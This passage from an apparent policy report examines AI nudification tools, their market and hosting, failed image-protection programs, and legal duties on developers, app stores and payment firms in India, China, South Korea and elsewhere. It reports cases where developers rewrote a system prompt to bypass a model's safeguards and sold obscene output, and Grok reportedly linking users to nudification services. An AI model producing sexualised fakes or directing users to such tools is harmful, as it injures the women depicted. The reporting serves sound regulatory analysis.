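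The figure of nearly 35,000 is not a current count, though later reports still quote it, including *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind these images. In early 2025, Civitai's rules forbade suggestive pictures of real people on the site but allowed models of real people if their sample pictures were innocuous. Civitai banned those models in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Users then moved thousands of them to Hugging Face, a larger hosting site, although Hugging Face's rules forbid content published without the depicted person's explicit consent.

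Although that suggests bans mainly move the files, Hawkins and colleagues found no Civitai model designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. The site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making CSAM and removing five to ten such models a month. A hosting site that checks uploads can evidently make a category of model harder to obtain, even if copies survive elsewhere.

Researchers have also tried to protect the photo instead of the model. Before posting a picture, the owner runs a program that makes tiny changes to it, which are meant to spoil any later edit by an AI model. This would be valuable if it worked, because it does not depend on the developer, the host or the offender. *BODYBENCH* (2026) tested four such programs on images of 648 invented, clothed adults. An attack counted as successful if the result was sexualised, looked natural and still showed a recognisable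 person. Protection held in only one configuration of one program, and only under a condition that no real defender can guarantee. The paper also found that the usual measures of image quality were almost useless for judging whether the protection had worked. On this evidence, the programs are not yet reliable enough for women to depend on or for ministries to recommend.

### The market for nudification tools

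Counts of visitors to nudification sites vary widely. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites a 2023 count by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025) gives a count from the institute's earlier work, and Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) gives a third.

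| Count | Period | Sites | Traffic in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| Puglielli and Craanen | May 2025 | 31 | 20.7 million visits |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors |

The institute's later count does not show that the market doubled in a year, because it covers nearly six times as many sites and includes face-swap programs and general editing tools that lack safeguards. Some of their visitors had other purposes. The institute's ten busiest sites received about 54 million visits a month, five times the total for Indicator's ten, but the gap more likely reflects different lists than rapid growth in a few months. Indicator's figures allow the fairest comparison over time because it tracks its own list, where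 traffic rose by 4% in six months. The market looks large and stable, and it had not shrunk by October 2025 despite that year's publicity and new laws.

Income is harder to establish. Lakatos's review of 85 sites for Indicator, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, produced an estimate of about $36 million a year, according to Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions*. One service claims to have paid $2.6 million to affiliates, who earn commissions for bringing in customers. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report for Graphika, could not verify the claim. If it is true, and commissions did not exceed the advertised maximum of 40%, those customers spent at least $6.5 million.

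In January 2026 the Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) counted 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could make sexualised images of women without their consent. *Dangerous by Design*, a follow-up investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, estimated that the apps it identified had 483 million downloads and lifetime revenue of more than $122 million. The stores rated 31 of them suitable for minors. Many people must have downloaded these apps for ordinary editing, so the download total is a poor measure of abuse. By June, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could no longer find such apps with the search terms that had worked in March.

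Nudification site operators depend on ordinary companies. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, served 104 of the 181 sites the institute studied. Lakatos found that customers could sign in with a Google account on 53 of the 85 sites he studied. The institute also found at least 12 groups of sites with a common operator, so when one site closes, its operator often has another ready. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, report that some services let other people launch their own nudification site on the same system.

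Closed services can also send customers to the nudification market. Patane saw Grok name nudification services and link to them when X users asked which app had undressed a woman. A company that blocks sexual edits in its image tool also needs its chatbot to refuse such questions.

There is little public data on where the customers live. Britain accounted for about 3.1 million, or 2%, of the 161 million visits over three months to the ten busiest sites the institute studied. Comparable figures for South Korea, India and Indonesia are hard to find. Indicator lists Brazil, Singapore and South Korea among the countries where boys had used these tools on classmates, but the list does not show how widespread the use was.

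### Requests in Korean, Hindi or Indonesian

No published evaluation seems to compare how well image safeguards work in Korean, Hindi or Indonesian and in English. OpenAI gives no results by language or country. Studies of text chatbots have found that refusals can be weaker in languages other than English, which is a reason to test image tools directly.

Language should affect some safeguards in a closed service more than others. A filter on requests has to recognize slang and euphemism, and one tested mostly in English may miss them in Hindi written in Latin letters. A check on the finished picture does not depend on the wording, so it may still stop a nude when the request filter fails in Indonesian. A company that only filters requests is therefore more exposed than one that also checks pictures.

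Cultural differences matter at the final check. NudeNet's labels cover exposed parts of the body, so, like StopNCII's definition, they miss an image edited to remove the headscarf of a woman who always wears one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue accepts that the threshold for a sexualised or degrading image varies between cultures, and mentions women in Muslim and migrant communities in particular. It also found a user asking Grok to put a woman in a niqab, a veil that covers the face, and a nudity test would miss that kind of image too.

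Developers could check what an edit changes as well as how much skin the result shows. A service could refuse, in any country, to remove or replace religious clothing in a photo of someone else. This would inconvenience costume designers and online shops that show customers in different clothes, and the service would have to take the user's word that a photo was of the user. It might also anger women who have stopped wearing a headscarf and want to edit their old photos. These drawbacks seem modest, but nobody has measured them.

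Testing would not require real victims. *BODYBENCH* used invented adults, and researchers could give the same kind of photos to each closed service with matching requests in English, Korean, Hindi and Indonesian. They could test headscarf removal as a separate category and add lawful requests, such as images for a swimwear shop's catalogue, to measure wrongful refusals. Speakers of each language would have to write the requests, because translations from English would miss the words that people in Seoul or Jakarta use.

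## Legal duties for developers, hosts and app stores

OpenAI and Google decide for themselves how firmly their image tools refuse requests, and the operator of a nudification tool has no reason to refuse any. Legislators can change this by imposing a duty on the tool's supplier, or on the companies that host, sell or advertise it. India and China already have rules for image generators. South Korea punishes people who make and keep the images more broadly than either country does, but requires much less of companies.

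### India's duty to prevent unlawful images

India's amended IT Rules apply to intermediaries whose services let users create or alter synthetic content. According to a summary in Chambers, a legal directory, these services must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to prevent content that breaks any law. The duty applies when a user requests an image, so in the earlier example it could cover all twelve fakes, including the nine the student never posted. India has no clear offence of making and keeping a fake of an adult, but that should not matter because the rules list non-consensual intimate imagery among the content services must prevent.

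It is less clear whether an image generator is an intermediary. Indian law defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or sends information on behalf of another person, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. Safe harbour also requires that the company did not select or modify the information. A tool that replaces a woman's clothes with an invented body has modified her photo, so a court could decide that its operator never had safe harbour. The duty would then add little, because losing safe harbour is the main sanction for breaking the rules.

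The operator might still be liable for the picture itself. Section 67 of the Information Technology Act makes it an offence to transmit obscene material, and a website does this when it sends a finished nude back to its customer, even if the customer commits no offence by keeping it. No Indian court seems to have ruled on this argument, and it would fail against a program that runs on the customer's own computer, because that program sends nothing.

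The wording also limits the duty to synthetic content that looks real, so a tool with crude results could fall outside it. The rules do not define what counts as a reasonable measure. X could have argued in January 2026 that limiting Grok's image editing to paying subscribers was reasonable, and the ministry would have had no published standard to compare it with.

### China's rules and the Alien Chat case

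China regulates image tools in more detail. Its 2023 rules cover "deep synthesis", the official term for software that generates or alters faces, voices and scenes. A service that edits faces must prompt its users to inform the person depicted and get that person's separate consent. Such a reference to consent is rare in duties on tools. But the service only has to prompt, so a user can lie about having consent and continue. Services must also check users' identities and review both what users submit and what the software produces. This should deter people who expect to be anonymous, but services also end up with a record of who made every lawful picture.

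China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for output as if they had produced it themselves. Providers must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the matter to the authorities. China added rules for AI companion services in 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

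The best-known prosecution concerned Alien Chat, a companion app where users talked to AI characters. Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) describes the findings of the Shanghai district court that first tried the case. From 2023 the developers connected the app to a foreign language model and rewrote its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The new prompt bypassed the model's restrictions so that it could keep producing obscene text. About 116,000 people registered, and 24,000 of them paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (roughly $520,000). Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene.

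In September 2025 the court sentenced the two defendants to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively, for making obscene material for profit. Both appealed. The appeal court adjourned its first hearing in January 2026 to seek expert opinions on the technology (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). On 3 December it kept both sentences but changed the offence to making and disseminating obscene material for profit (Beijing News, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*).

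The authorities had disagreed about the offence throughout. Police detained one of the developers for making obscene material, prosecutors indicted him for disseminating it, and the district court convicted him of making it. If the developer of an image tool "makes" each picture, he is guilty even when only one customer sees it. If he only disseminates pictures, prosecutors have to argue that delivering one privately to the customer who ordered it counts as dissemination, which is a strained reading. Convicting on both grounds avoids the choice. The newspapers did not report the appeal court's reasons.

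A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, had already applied the first theory to pictures. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes how a former programmer at a large game company and five others got past a model's safety limits and sold a service on a foreign platform. Customers chose a character, chatted with it and spent credits on pictures. The service produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones but took in only $24,000. Investigators classed over 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 stills as obscene. The six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

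The defendants argued that the customers had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that customers could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. One of its judges, Zhu Zhanglin, told the newspaper that developers who tamper with a model's safety mechanism cannot use "technical neutrality" as a defence. She also said that courts should not let the sheer number of AI images inflate sentences, and should distinguish public distribution from closed exchanges. This is sensible, because the existing thresholds date from when producing thousands of pictures took effort.

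In both cases the developers had deliberately disabled the model's safeguards, so neither conviction shows that a company commits a crime by installing weak ones. Both convictions were for obscenity, so prosecutors did not have to consider whether the material depicted a real person. In Alien Chat's case, the material was text. If someone put a Chinese woman's photo into such a service, its operator might be imprisoned without her having any role in the case.

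### South Korea and four other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 after a year of preparation, which was insufficient according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Apart from labelling, its main duties apply to very large models, trained with at least 10^26 operations, and to high-impact uses such as medical care and hiring. Apps that make fake nude images of women fall into neither group. Foreign companies must appoint a local representative only if they exceed certain thresholds, such as a million daily users in South Korea, so most nudification services would not need one. A bill of 8 July 2026 to amend the act includes labelling exemptions for editing tools and cultural products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

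The Huh bill on fictional people, which Jung describes, would punish those who make, share or keep the pictures, but it does not appear to cover supplying the software. For now, prosecutors can charge the operator of a tool only as an accomplice to customers' crimes under Article 14-2. South Korean law requires a lighter sentence for a helper than for the main offender, which is an odd result when the helper has thousands of customers.

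Other countries have rules or draft rules that only partly cover tools. The entry for Brazil describes the bill as the Senate passed it in December 2024, before it went to the lower house.

| Country | Rule or draft | Effect on a nudification tool |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 2020 regulation on private electronic systems; the government has also drafted presidential regulations on AI ethics and a national roadmap | Operators may not "facilitate" prohibited content, the ground for blocking Grok |
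| Vietnam | AI Law, in force since March 2026 | Bans the use of AI to break the law or to deceive people by simulating real persons |
| Malaysia | Online Safety Act, in force since January 2026 | Covers licensed platforms and networks, so a standalone tool is outside it |
| Brazil | AI bill | Would ban systems that enable or facilitate CSAM, with no equivalent for adults |

Vietnam's ban on deceptive simulation fits these tools poorly, because they advertise their pictures as fakes and their customers are not deceived. Vietnam's ban on using AI to break other laws is more promising, but it depends on what those laws prohibit. Indonesia's "facilitate" provision is the broadest of these and requires no proof of the operator's intent, but it depends on what the Pornography Law prohibits, which causes other problems.

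### Punishing only the user

Legislators who want to go further can choose from several kinds of rule. Each would have to work against closed services such as ChatGPT, developers of open-weight models, and operators of nudification tools. Each can be judged by whether the person under the duty can prevent the harm, whether the country can enforce the rule, how much lawful use it would block, and who bears the loss when it fails.

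Supporters of punishing only the user regard an image model as a general tool, like a camera or Photoshop. They argue that software cannot detect whether a classmate agreed to a picture, so responsibility belongs to the man who uploaded her photo, who knows whether she agreed and chose to do it. They add that he usually lives in the country whose police are looking for him, and that punishing only him takes nothing from lawful users. xAI took much the same position when it sued one of its users in July 2026.

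The user can prevent the harm more easily than anyone else, but the law deals with users one at a time, after the image exists, and many are too young for prison or have no money for damages. The supplier keeps the income from every user the police never find. In India, Japan and Hong Kong, holding only the user liable also leaves nobody responsible for an image that its maker keeps private, because making it is not clearly an offence there.

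China has held both users and suppliers liable. In July 2026, a few months before the Alien Chat ruling, China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported a decision against users. South Korea could also cover both by adding an offence for suppliers alongside Article 14-2.

### Reasonable care and testing

*Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a policy proposal, argues for duties further up the deepfake supply chain. It describes a chain that starts with a small number of model developers, model providers and companies that rent out computing power, and widens to billions of people who could make a deepfake. A government can supervise a few dozen companies more easily than a billion users. The proposal would require reasonable measures at each step, so that no single company has to catch everything.

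This duty suits closed services. ChatGPT and Gemini refused every request in a test by Reuters reporters that Grok largely failed, so the duty would require only what Grok's competitors have already achieved. Its weak point is the word "reasonable", which lawyers could argue over for years. A regulator could make the word concrete by publishing its own version of the multilingual test suggested earlier for researchers. It could run the test before a service launches and again after major updates, and require the company to publish the service's failures and wrongful refusals.

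Enforcement depends on what a company has to lose in the country, as India and Indonesia found with Grok. A small country could still rely on another regulator's published results or adopt the same test, so that a company that fails in Seoul has to explain the failure to regulators in Manila.

The original developer of an open-weight model cannot control retrained copies, so its duty should end at release. Any company that runs the model as a service should then take on the duty. For nudification tools the duty is nearly meaningless, because a careful provider would have to turn away its customers.

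A duty of care also leaves some victims without compensation. A company that has passed the tests has met its duty even if an image still gets through, and the woman in the picture bears the loss unless she can recover it from the user.

### Banning purpose-built tools

Supporters of a ban say that a nudification tool has no lawful use worth protecting. They argue that it accepts a photo of anyone without that person's consent and makes money because most of those people would refuse. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the EU's ban on nudification apps had begun to apply on the 2nd. During the Grok scandal, the British government promised to create its own offence.

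Such a ban matters most where making a fake is not a crime. In Japan or Hong Kong, a tool's customers commit no offence until they publish the result, so its operator cannot be an accomplice before then. A separate offence of supplying the tool would apply whatever the customers did. South Korea is considering this approach for sites that distribute illegal sexual footage. *정부, '불법사이트 특별수사팀' 신설* (서, 2026) reports that operators of those sites are now liable only as accomplices to other people's crimes. The government may make opening a site an offence in itself, like opening a gambling house. Extending that plan to sites that generate the images would need only a short addition to the bill.

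A ban on tools for undressing people in images is hard to draft because it must define a tool's purpose. If the definition depends on advertising, an operator can avoid the ban by renaming an "undress anyone" tool an "AI outfit changer". If it covers every editor that can produce a nude, it bans Photoshop. A workable definition would depend on the tool's design as well as its advertising, including preset buttons for removing clothes, sample pictures, prices per nude and the absence of any check. It could also cover operators who keep offering a tool after learning that customers mostly use it to undress people. The ban would not cover an open-weight model with many other uses, but it would cover a small add-on file trained to produce nudes of one named woman.

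A ban would prevent little lawful use, since adults could still use local software to undress pictures of themselves. Its main weakness is enforcement, because operators hide their names and host their sites abroad. South Korea's regulator blocked 64 AI pornography sites in August 2026 and promised to keep watching (OECD, *South Korea Blocks 64 AI Deepfake Porn Sites for Rights Violations*, 2026), but blocking does not find the operators. A ban is more useful against local developers. The six men in Yuyao sold their service through a foreign platform, but the police still found them because they lived in China.

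### Liability regardless of fault

Under this rule, often called strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it took every precaution. Supporters argue that the company earns money from the risk, can insure against it and knows how its own system works. A victim has no access to the training data, filters or logs, so she can hardly prove which precaution the company failed to take. If the company must pay anyway, it will decide which safeguards are worth the money, and regulators don't have to define "reasonable" precautions.

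Brazil's Consumer Protection Code could make developers liable without a new AI law. It holds suppliers liable for harm from defective services even if they were not at fault, and it treats everyone harmed as a consumer, including people who never bought anything. A woman whose photo someone else edited could argue that the code covers her and that a service that digitally undresses strangers is defective. The company would reply that the user alone caused the harm, which is a defence under the code, so the outcome would depend on whether the judge considered the misuse predictable. It would be hard for a company to argue that such misuse was unpredictable after January 2026.

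Making companies pay for every failure could harm lawful users more than a duty of care does. A company might refuse all edits of people in swimwear, or leave a small market where it earns less than one adverse judgment would cost. The rule would also burden open-weight developers most heavily and most arbitrarily, because they would have to pay for images that strangers made with modified copies of a model they gave away and cannot withdraw. Nudification operators would be liable too, but nobody can enforce a judgment against a company they cannot find.

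The student's classmate in the earlier example would have quite different claims under these rules. The table assumes that her country lets victims sue for a breach of each duty.

| Rule | Whom she could claim from | What she would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Punish only the user | The student | That he made the images |
| Reasonable care and testing | The company running the tool | That it fell short of the standard and that this let the images through |
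| Ban on purpose-built tools | The operator, if anyone can find it | That its tool made the images and that it was built for this purpose |
| Liability regardless of fault | The company, whatever it did to prevent them | That its tool made the images |
| Duties on hosts, stores and payment firms | Probably nobody, unless they ignored a notice | That they knew and did nothing |

In every row except the first, she needs to know which tool he used. She may learn this only if the police examine his laptop or a provenance record survives in the file.

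### App stores, hosts, advertisers and payment firms

Companies that host or distribute nudification tools are easier to find than the tools' operators. They have offices, bank accounts and reputations, and most of them already forbid these tools in their own terms. Supporters of placing legal duties on these companies say the law would only hold them to those terms. The Tech Transparency Project counted 102 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores, which suggests that the two companies don't fully enforce their rules.

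China's deep synthesis rules explicitly require app stores to check whether a face-editing app has completed its security assessment and registration, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Other countries could impose a simpler duty on stores to search for these apps, remove them within days of a notice, and close the developer's account so that the same app does not return under another name. South Korea has shown that it can regulate these stores, since a 2021 law forced Apple and Google to allow other payment systems inside apps. But enforcement has been slow. In October 2023 the regulator proposed fines of 68 billion won for breaches of that law, and it had still not imposed them two years later.

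Many customers first hear of a tool through advertising. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind a group of nudification apps called CrushAI, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded ad review. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had counted more than 8,000 of its advertisements on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025. Meta based its claim on its own advertising terms, so the case could go ahead even though Hong Kong has no law against such tools. Even if Meta wins, the apps can keep operating without those advertisements, and a platform that has earned money from thousands of them is an unreliable enforcer. A legal duty to verify advertisers would apply regardless of when the platform decides to sue.

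South Korea's plan of August 2026 targets the income of illegal sites more directly. The government analysed 34,628 sites that the national support centre had recorded since 2018 and found that 6,683 were still reachable, 2,851 of them only through a virtual private network. It counted 40,686 banner advertisements on 1,674 sites, mostly for gambling and prostitution. Police files on 126 sites showed criminal proceeds of about 30.4 billion won, or $22 million. According to 서, the government wants to ban advertising on such sites, freeze accounts linked to them, and jointly ask foreign hosts and content delivery networks to stop serving them. It would also pass Korean victims' complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission when a site keeps ignoring deletion requests.

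The plan targets sites that distribute footage and earn money from banner ads, whereas nudification tools sell subscriptions and credits. Because those tools need card payments, freezing accounts could hurt them more. Freezing accounts should also be harder to evade than blocking. The government identified 385 groups of sites that probably share an operator, with some operators running more than 20 sites at once. Such an operator can register a new web address for very little money, but opening a new merchant account requires someone to pass an identity check.

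Model-hosting sites are harder to regulate. They can remove a model of a named woman when notified, and Civitai's upload checks suggest that they can block some categories of upload. But a host cannot tell what someone will do with a general-purpose model after downloading it. A country outside the West also has little leverage over Hugging Face except to block it, which would cut off its own researchers. Developers in mainland China have had to rely on domestic alternatives and mirrors since they lost access to the site in 2023.

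Duties on payment companies have the largest side effects. In April 2024 the Japanese shop DLsite, which sells comics and games, stopped accepting Visa and Mastercard after a dispute over adult works. In July 2025 the games site itch.io removed all adult games from its search results under pressure from payment companies, including games that broke no law. A bank has no interest in checking whether a picture shows a real person, so it drops the customer. Any payment duty should therefore apply only to merchants on an official list of purpose-built tools, with stated reasons and a right to appeal. Otherwise payment firms will extend it to everyone who sells anything sexual.

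### The objection from open-model developers

People who favour open models say that most of these duties are designed for companies that keep control of their models. A developer who publishes a model loses that control, so holding the developer responsible for every later copy would in effect forbid publication. They say this would leave countries such as India and Indonesia dependent on a few mostly American companies for image tools in their own languages, and deprive researchers of the models they use to study safeguards. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that rules should be based on marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add to what people could already do without them.

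The harm that open-weight models add is not negligible for sexual fakes, since nudification operators typically build on them. *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026) lists the erosion of guardrails in open-source models first when defining the problem. The argument that releasing an open model adds little risk is stronger for new models. Older models that can produce such images are already on many people's computers, so a strict duty on new open models would do little to stop a student from making a fake nude of a classmate.

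A fair division would give the original developer light duties at release, such as filtering CSAM and pornography from the training data and publishing test results. It would put heavier duties on anyone who retrains the model for nudity, offers it as a paid service or hosts a version that imitates a real person. Some advocates would accept this. It doesn't deal with people who download a model and retrain it alone at home, who could be prosecuted only for making the images.

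### Duties that depend on obscenity

Rights groups fear that a duty to prevent "obscene" output would suppress far more than fakes of real people. A company that must guess what a ministry considers indecent will block anything close to it. Consenting adults would lose tools for making sexual images of themselves, and clinics would be unable to generate previews of breast reconstruction. Gay and transgender people would probably lose more than others because officials often regard their ordinary lives as sexual.

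There is good evidence for this fear in existing laws. The official explanation of Indonesia's Pornography Law lists gay and lesbian sex among "deviant" acts, alongside sex with corpses and animals. In January 2018 Google removed the gay dating app Blued from its Indonesian store after the government demanded it, so Indonesia already has a precedent for a duty on app stores that is unrelated to consent. Police in China have also used Article 363, the offence in both AI cases, to arrest women who write gay romantic fiction for a website based in Taiwan. India's duty on image tools covers non-consensual imagery and CSAM, but also obscene, vulgar or indecent material.

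Governments could reply that obscenity is already illegal in these countries, so a tool that produces it should not be exempt. That is consistent, but a rule against pornography doesn't help the woman in a fake, and it gives companies a reason to spend their effort on filtering nudity in general. Such a filter would block a nude of an invented adult but allow a picture that puts a real colleague in a bikini.

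A duty that depends on consent would restrict fewer legitimate uses. A careful company would still refuse all sexual edits of real people, but a clinic could get an exemption for a separate service that records each patient's consent. The duty would not cover drawings, fiction or invented adults. India could make most of this change by deleting a few words from its rules, since their references to non-consensual intimate imagery and CSAM already cover the images that victims complain about.
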